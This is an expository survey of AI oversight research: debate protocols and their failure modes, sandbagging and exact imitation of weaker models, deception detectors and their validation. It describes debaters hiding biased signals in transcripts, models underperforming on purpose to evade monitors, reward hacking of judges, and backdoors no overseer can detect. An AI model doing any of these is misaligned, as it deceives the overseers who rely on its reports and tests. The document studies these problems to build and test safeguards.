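Suppose the debaters disagree about how many of a dam's 16 steel gates have cracked. They narrow the dispute to gate 15, which Alice calls cracked and Bob calls sound, but the judge can't inspect it.

Let C be the way an honest debater who had seen a crack in the gate would argue, including its answers to every possible question, and let S be the same for an honest debater who had seen a sound gate. A skilled liar can imitate either C or S.

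| Gate 15 | Alice says "cracked" | Bob says "sound" | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | honest, argues as in C | lies, imitates S | C against S |
| Sound | lies, imitates C | honest, argues as in S | C against S |

Changing the state of the gate swaps which debater is honest and which is lying, but the transcripts have the same distribution, so the total variation distance is 0. If both states are equally likely, the judge is right half the time. Further rounds and cross-examination don't help, because C and S already include the replies. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

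The symmetry breaks if the liar is clumsy, if the judge knows that cracks are rare, or if an inspector occasionally examines a disputed gate. If the inspector examines one disputed gate in ten and the judge guesses about the rest, the honest debater wins 55% of the time. Like spot checks on graders, these inspections can make honesty earn more reward than lying in training, provided that the debaters can't predict which gates the inspector will examine.

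### What the theorems assume about basic facts

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. These are questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. The judge is a fast program H, and the answer to question q is "yes" if Alice can make a statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, that leads H to accept:

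∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The judge H receives q itself, so the theorem assumes that H has the basic facts. If q is too large to read, such as a large image, the debaters can reveal parts of it, but only if they can't falsify what they reveal.

Later theorems replace direct access with an oracle, a black box that answers questions. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the oracle represents human judgment and other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. Under suitable conditions, the judge needs only a fixed number of oracle queries, however long the computation is. To train a system that drafts contracts, for example, a person would read a few sentences of each contract instead of all of it. The honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing time, even against a liar with unlimited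 time. But the judge and both debaters use the same oracle, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these theorems treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If the oracle includes a sensor that someone has tampered with, an honest debate will reach the conclusion that follows from the false reading.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one he considers wrong. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 33 bits for a billion steps. If the answer depends on n facts, the judge must also read at least log₂ n bits. This is because the judge must be able to reach every one of those facts, and a judge who reads l bits, choosing each based on the ones before,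 can reach at most 2ˡ different places.

The judge therefore reads very few facts in any one debate, but must be able to read any of them. If the judge could not read some fact, changing it would leave H unchanged, and perfect play would lead to the same verdict with or without the change, as in the mirrored debate.

### Cheap talk and provable statements

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that speakers can make freely and nobody can verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the more an expert's interests differ from the listener's, the less the expert's cheap talk can convey. Provable statements can convey much more. In 1995, Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi studied speakers who share the same information, have conflicting interests and can prove only some of what they say. They found that the listener can learn the truth even when the speakers can prove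 surprisingly little.

In a simple example, a diamond is in one of 100 closed boxes, and Alice and Bob both know which one. Each can prove to the judge only that a single box of their choice is empty. Alone, Alice could reduce the possibilities only from 100 to 99. In a debate, she names a box as the one with the diamond, and Bob wins if he can show that it is empty. Alice's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth, and the judge learns where the diamond is without seeing inside any box.

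Finding one box among 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, but a proof that one box is empty supplies only about 0.01 bits. The rest comes from the outside assumption that Bob would have exposed a lie if he could. If Alice and Bob were secretly working together, Bob's silence would provide no information.

Irving and colleagues describe the same effect in a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the debaters can see and the judge can't. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits she is right.

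They also ran an experiment with handwritten digits in which the judge was a small neural network. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. This made it particularly easy for liars to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

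### Verified quotations

In experiments with text, debaters show the judge quotations instead of pixels. They read a story from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and short quotations, which a program checks against the story. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges were 88% accurate with such debates and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who saw neither the story nor a debate.

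Verified quotations give the judge some evidence that a liar can't fabricate, since a liar can imitate an honest debater's manner but can't get a quotation verified if it isn't in the story. A verified quotation can still mislead out of context, so the judge relies on the opponent to quote the surrounding text.

In the usual design, as in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers about a story hidden from the judge, then swap sides. The copies are equally skilled, so if the judge is right more than half the time, either the judge has some evidence about the story or the truth is easier to argue for. Debate offers less when there is no hidden text. In that case, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it did not significantly outperform asking the weaker model that served as judge.

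*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much access to the source text helps AI judges when there is no debate. The judges looked for errors in summaries that were internally consistent but contradicted the source. On news summaries, a judge that hadn't seen the article found 93% of the errors but also wrongly flagged 80% of the correct material. With the article, it wrongly flagged 31%. In a second test, on 1,100 claims, the strongest judge without the source scored 0.119 lower in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) than a mid-level judge with it. Among judges without the source, balanced accuracy varied by at most 0.022, so using a more capable judge did little to make up for the missing text.

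Human judges can benefit from a debate even without verified quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser that was wrong half the time didn't improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance.

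This doesn't contradict the mirrored debate, because the people had relevant background knowledge. The debaters may also have been worse at arguing for falsehoods, since their developers had trained them to be truthful. A model trained to win from either side might not have this weakness.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even if the judge can check any single step, the debaters may not know which step to show the judge. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after testing debate with human debaters and judges. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the flaw.

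One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test proves it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them with known methods would take an impractical amount of computation. A liar who claims the number is prime can split the claim in two, saying that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one half is false, but the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number to know which. The liar can keep splitting the range, and almost every small range the debate might reach in fact contains no factor.

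An honest debater may need an equally long argument, and the liar can then object that it must contain a mistake. Either way, the judge hears one side say that the argument is almost certainly sound and the other say that some unknown step is wrong. If a flawed argument has one bad step among 1,000 and the judge checks ten at random, the total variation distance between what the judge sees in the flawed and sound cases is 1%, so the judge's lowest possible error rate is 49.5%. Unlike in the mirrored debate, the judge could find the difference by checking all 1,000 steps.

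Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. The liar repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They didn't expect the RSA example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. In physics, though, an expert may be suspicious because of long experience they can't turn into an argument the judge would follow. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is short or because it fails only if many steps are wrong.

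### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction and loses points if she was wrong.

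Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, which averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If all ten were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time. So Alice gains on average when she knows something Bob doesn't, but not when they are equally uncertain. The proof shows that Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, using not much more compute than she does. The compute needed grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step can have only a few.

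An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is correct but fragile. The theorem therefore requires ρ-stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. When two-thirds of all studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ = 4. When only 50 of 99 studies support it, a single error is enough and ρ = 50. For a conclusion that needs all of 1,000 subclaims, ρ = 1,000. The protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when they are unstable, so it rejects both. The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice knows the answer to every subclaim she uses and that the final human judgment is correct. (The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which the researchers fixed by redefining stability.)

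This guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol without these limitations. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate. If Alice falsely reports that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, at least a quarter of her supporting papers must be false entries, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one. With five levels of such claims, each debate has at least a 1/4⁵ = 1/1,024 chance of catching her, and about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance. With 99 papers per claim, checking everything would mean examining 9.5 billion final claims.

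Honesty is then the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can find the false claim with substantially fewer queries. Long chains of reasoning therefore remain as hard as before. If every claim depends on two others that must both be true, ρ is 2 at each level, and the number of debates required is roughly the number of steps in the whole argument.

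### Hidden messages in winning arguments

A debater can often choose among several true arguments that would all win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies debaters who use this freedom to pursue a second goal. For example, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. An overseer who looks only at verdicts can't distinguish this debater from one with no second goal.

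The model is a version of doubly-efficient debate with up to T rounds. In each round, Alice reports the probability that the next step of a computation gives a certain result, and Bob can challenge her if the report seems inaccurate. Alice also knows a hidden yes/no fact. She raises every report by a small amount Δ if the fact is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. The number d measures how strongly errors in single steps can affect the final result.

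If Δ is below 1/(16d), the bias hardly changes Alice's chance of winning. But the transcript's information about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the fact is fully revealed. The theorem requires d to be at least 150, so Δ must be below 1/2,400. At that limit, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. The transcript therefore reveals very little about the fact in short debates, but can reveal a lot in the very long computations that debate is meant to check.

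As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average deviation over the last W rounds. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average, while a constant bias remains, so this check can detect biases of about 1/(d√W), or 1/(16d) with a window of 256 rounds. Alice's chance of winning with a detectable bias falls to at most 1/150, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Auditing the window gives the judge more work, and smaller biases still go undetected. Alice could also keep the average near zero by alternately raising and lowering her reports in a prearranged pattern, and the researchers claim protection only against the constant bias.

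### When the judge is systematically wrong

A debate that ends with a human judgment relies on that judgment for its ground truth. A vote among several people can correct random mistakes but not errors they share. Suppose people misjudge 1% of simple claims, and always the same ones. A correct argument with 1,000 necessary steps then contains about ten that the judge would reject, and a dishonest opponent who knows which they are can win by challenging any of them. A dishonest debater can also build a false argument whose only false step is one that people believe.

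Training can make this worse, because debaters that win by exploiting the judge's errors will learn to do so more often. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in research by AI agents, where the remaining mistakes would mainly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper adds that debate has no good way to combine evidence from related sources. Ten correct studies that share one doubtful assumption can lead to an overconfident conclusion, even though none contains a false claim for an opponent to attack.

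Judges can also go wrong when all the stated facts are true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. The debaters were not allowed to invent facts, but in most of the debates one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon or extra length. This shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The researchers applied each style equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the shift came from style rather than from which side was right. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers also kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller without this filter.

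AI judges make regular errors of their own. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), accepting wrong answers accounted for at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 test conditions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can keep such a judge reliable during training. They trained a Gemini model to solve math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to make wrong solutions convincing. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

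In preliminary runs, however, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. It soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

Irving and colleagues suggest that if people judge some kinds of debate better than others, it may be enough to know which questions they can't judge reliably. To find out, an overseer can hold debates on questions with known answers and measure how often the honest side wins. The results apply to other questions only if the judges make similar errors on those questions.

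## Models that behave exactly like weaker or more honest ones

An overseer can score a system on questions with known answers, but a low score may mean either that the system couldn't do better or that it was holding back. The difference matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where developers take a low score as reassurance. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, studies what such tests can establish, starting from the evaluator's limits instead of the system's.

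### Inputs that an evaluator can tell apart

Mahran describes every evaluator and every AI system by the inputs it can tell apart. Inputs it cannot tell apart form a group, and these groups make up its partition. A system is at least as sharp as an evaluator if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. The theory's one axiom is that a system gives the same reply to all inputs in any one of its groups.

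Suppose the inputs are four worked solutions to a math problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. (Mahran's example has twenty.) The evaluator looks only at the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into two groups, those ending in 3 and those ending in 8.

In the echo test, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as what it sent. Here, any solution with the same final answer passes. Three systems might reply as follows:

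| Input | Sees everything, but hides that it notices flaws | Sees only the final answer | Notices flaws, but mistakes 8 for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 |
| valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 3 (fails) |
| flawed, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | flawed, 3 (fails) |

The system that hides its ability and the one that sees only the final answer give identical replies, and both pass. The system that mistakes 8 for 3 fails, even though it notices flaws that the evaluator misses.

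Mahran proves both halves of this pattern in general. If a system is at least as sharp as its evaluator, any inputs that look the same to the system also look the same to the evaluator. The system can therefore produce any behavior that depends only on differences the evaluator can detect, and it can pass every test the evaluator can grade, provided each input has an acceptable reply. If instead two inputs look the same to the system but have no acceptable reply in common, the system gives both the same reply and fails at least one.

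A system can pass the echo test on every input only if it can tell apart all the inputs that the evaluator can. No other test that this evaluator can grade shows more about which inputs the system can tell apart. Passing therefore gives a lower limit on what the system can distinguish, but no upper limit. Telling inputs apart is also necessary for a task but not sufficient, since a program that copies its input passes every echo test and can't solve any problems.

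A failed test shows that a system confuses some pair of inputs only if the system was trying to pass. Suppose an overseer treats failure as a sign of hidden ability and tests every input. The overseer will flag every honest system that misses a distinction the overseer can make, such as one that mistakes an 8 for a 3, but will not flag any system that successfully poses as the overseer's equal while hiding greater ability.

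### Exact imitation of a weaker system

Suppose we add a second evaluator that looks only at the reasoning, so that the two evaluators together can tell all four solutions apart. A system that sees everything can now prove that it notices flaws, if it cooperates. But if it keeps replying "valid", it fails on the flawed solutions in exactly the same way as the system that sees only the final answer.

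The symmetry here swaps a weak system for a capable one that imitates it. If the imitation is exact, both systems give the same replies, so an evaluator that sees only behavior cannot tell them apart, however skilled it is or however hard its questions are. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behavioral tests alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability is assuming that the model cooperated.

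The same argument applies to honesty and good intentions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that can detect a signal correlated with being tested. Two such systems may produce the same distribution of test results yet behave differently elsewhere. Good behavior in a finite test then shows only that a system is one of the systems that behave well in that test.

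### What the theorems assume

The axiom requires fixed behavior, so it excludes systems that remember earlier questions, as well as systems that reply at random unless the evaluator can control the randomness. A system that replies at random can pass by luck, but if it can't tell two inputs apart, its replies to both come from the same distribution. When a fraction λ of those replies suits one input, at most 1 − λ suits the other, so the system passes both with probability at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than 1/4. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the probability of passing every time is at most 1/4⁵, or about 0.1%.

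Certain detection also requires the evaluator to try every input, and Mahran doesn't calculate how many inputs a realistic test would need.

The theory also puts no limit on computation. It proves that a rule for imitating the weaker system exists, but not that a real system could find or run it. A real system would also have to know how the weaker one behaves. Real imitations may therefore be imperfect.

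### Errors, channels and noise

Replies alone don't reveal even an imperfect imitation, because some honest system would give the same ones. The overseer also needs to know how honest weak models err. Suppose honest models that score 65% overall get 90% of the easy questions right and 40% of the hard ones, and a new model gets 65% of each. The new model's errors are unusual for its total score. To find out how often honest models produce such a pattern, Mahran recommends testing honestly weak models with the same total score as a control group. This comparison fails if a system reproduces the honest models' pattern of errors as well as their total score.

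Another anchor is a channel that the system can't influence. Suppose an AI agent reports whether it ran the software tests and whether it opened a customer's file, while a server log that it can't edit records only whether the tests ran. The agent can lie undetected about the file but not about the tests. Mahran proves that, in general, a system controlling one channel can make the overseer mistake one situation for another only if all the other channels read the same in both. For this to hold, the overseer must compare the channels, and the system's actions must not disturb the ones it doesn't control.

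By this standard, the reasoning that many models write before answering is a weak second channel, because the same model writes the answer. Mahran cites experiments by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel in which a monitor read the reasoning of models told to underperform. Among the attempts that succeeded in lowering the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models didn't know they were being monitored and 16–36% when they did.

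Overseers can also change the model. Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights, which normally lowers their scores. When the models were told to underperform, the noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns an unchanged model. The researchers tested only one model that underperformed without being told to, so the evidence for such models is more limited. In a blind exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors couldn't reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from benign ones. Probes and further training helped but also raised false alarms.

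### When the overseer sees only text

Tony Mason and Vaastav Anand argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that no one can tell knowledge from fluent invention from the text alone. Their example is a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay, which exists in one possible world but not in another. They define an honest system as one that answers correctly where the study exists and declines to answer where it doesn't, each with probability at least 1 − ε.

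Their first theorem assumes that the system's reply depends only on the question. The question is the same in both worlds, so the system gives each of the two replies with the same probability in both. If the system were honest in both worlds, these two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε). That is impossible when ε is below one half, because the sum would exceed 1.

This theorem is narrower than it sounds. In a world where the study exists, the training data may mention it, and the model's weights would then differ from those of a model trained in the other world. The definition also counts "I don't know" as dishonest whenever an answer exists. The theorem is therefore mainly about missing knowledge, and it doesn't involve an overseer.

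In the second theorem, the system can look up documents, but checking a particular made-up answer exceeds the overseer's budget in both worlds. The overseer sees the same thing and gives the same reward in both, so the reward for this answer can't teach the system to give it in one world and decline in the other. A series of judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. But like the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues, this one leaves open how training generalizes. A system might learn to decline whenever it finds no source in cases that are easier to check, and then do the same here.

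Mason and Anand then measured how much an overseer would gain from seeing more than a model's text. They put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions were unanswerable, such as those about invented diseases. When asked how confident they were, the models tended to report more confidence in made-up answers than in correct ones (AUROC 0.28 to 0.36). Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757, while no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70.

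The researchers used these signals to decide which answers an overseer should check, and replaced the made-up answers it found with refusals. Without checks, 75.8% of the replies were correct. The first row below is an estimate that assumes the overseer corrects every error it finds.

| How the overseer chooses answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (estimate) | 78% | 81% | 83% |
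| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Entropy beat length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. But length is a feature of the text, and it did clearly better than chance, so the text partly distinguished knowledge from invention in these tests. The theorem describes a worst case that the experiments didn't reach. The experiments also let the overseer check any answer it chose, whereas the theorem assumes that the overseer can't make some checks.

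The signal reversed for citations because models produced invented references more fluently than real ones, which require specific details. The overseer therefore had to look references up. Entropy measures uncertainty, not honesty, and none of the models was deliberately deceptive. A system that has the correct information but confidently states a falsehood might show no unusual entropy. Mason and Anand leave open whether training could break the link between entropy and correctness. Many providers also no longer let outsiders see the probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

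### Access to internals

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how detection improves as an auditor sees more of a model. In one task, the auditor had to find lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. It saw the reply first, then the word probabilities, then the activations of one hidden layer after another, starting nearest the output. Access to the first of these layers was crucial, and more data or computing power helped modestly. Seeing more layers did not always help with kinds of lie missing from the training examples. In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response or its response to a different input. Access to internals was decisive in this task, and the early layers helped most.

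Examining internals can distinguish two models that behave identically, because they may compute the same replies differently. If a probe of those internals gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but if the readings are the same, the probe may have missed a distinction the model makes. As Mahran points out, a probe can prove that a distinction is absent only if it preserves all the information in the representation it reads. Even unlimited access would not always be enough, since Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behavior that no overseer with realistic computing power can detect.

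A deception probe also needs cases of deception to share an internal feature that it can detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the analogy of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one through a separate search of possible moves. Strategic deception might likewise be a regular pattern in a model's behavior without a shared internal cause.

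### Why deception detectors are hard to validate

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need cases known to be deceptive and cases known to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such cases for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They describe three obstacles.

Some apparent deception is only a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then go out and play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can test this by changing what the owner seems to believe. If the dog whines the same way at an obviously skeptical owner, the whining is probably a reflex. Similarly, a model trained to give false answers after a certain cue may be trying to mislead, or it may only have learned to respond to the cue.

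Some apparent deception is role-play, in which a model says false things as a character without lying to the user. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

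The prompt can also change what the model believes. Researchers often label an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says in another setting. In one of the test sets in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, a model counts as lying if it denies knowing the user's gender after showing elsewhere that it knows. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen through fairly extensive questioning. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini readily dropped the role once told it could stop. So when Gemini was simply told that it was Qwen, its claim may have been a sincere mistake.

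### Workarounds and planted beliefs

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but incomplete:

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention | Researchers must still establish what it believes and whether role-play counts |
| Use cases in which the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive | The detector may recognize only openly stated intentions, and future models may not state them |
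| Train a known belief into the model | The belief may not take hold, or the model may learn only a reflex |
| Study behavior that arises by itself in realistic tasks | There are more innocent explanations to rule out, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalizes | Without genuine cases, nobody can test whether it does |

Training a specific belief into a model comes closest to providing ground truth about what it believes, but someone still has to check that the model holds that belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the belief. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was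 female, so it used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

Three detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when models were prompted to lie. Their medians on the 13 trained models were 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in an earlier study of deception probes. The probes had appeared to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%, but they caught 73% after correction.

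Detectors may still be useful as one of many tools for finding bad behavior, but these results don't support claims such as a 95% probability that a model lacks a particular goal. Cooney and colleagues also point out that researchers can't show that a model secretly believes something unless they already have a way to detect the belief, so their test sets can't include a lie that leaves no trace. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using censored models, whose secrets researchers didn't plant, but someone must still establish what those models know.

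Even when the labels are right, a probe trained only on honest answers may follow the model's output instead of the truth, as some probes on the quirky models did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training truth probes on labeled deceptive examples as well as honest ones, where such examples exist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that some probes described as deception detectors had in effect learned from examples of lying in general, and that a probe trained on plain factual statements can struggle with conversations.

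Smith and colleagues suggest one test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled systems play a game in which lying sometimes pays off, and only one of them has the detector. If the detector is useless, the system that has it should win about half the games. It would win at least 60 of 100 by chance only about 3% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the detector works in that game. The detector might still have learned something specific to the game, such as which role has a reason to lie, so researchers would have to repeat the test with other games. Even then, the detector might miss real attempts to deceive an overseer, because these might not resemble bluffing in a game.
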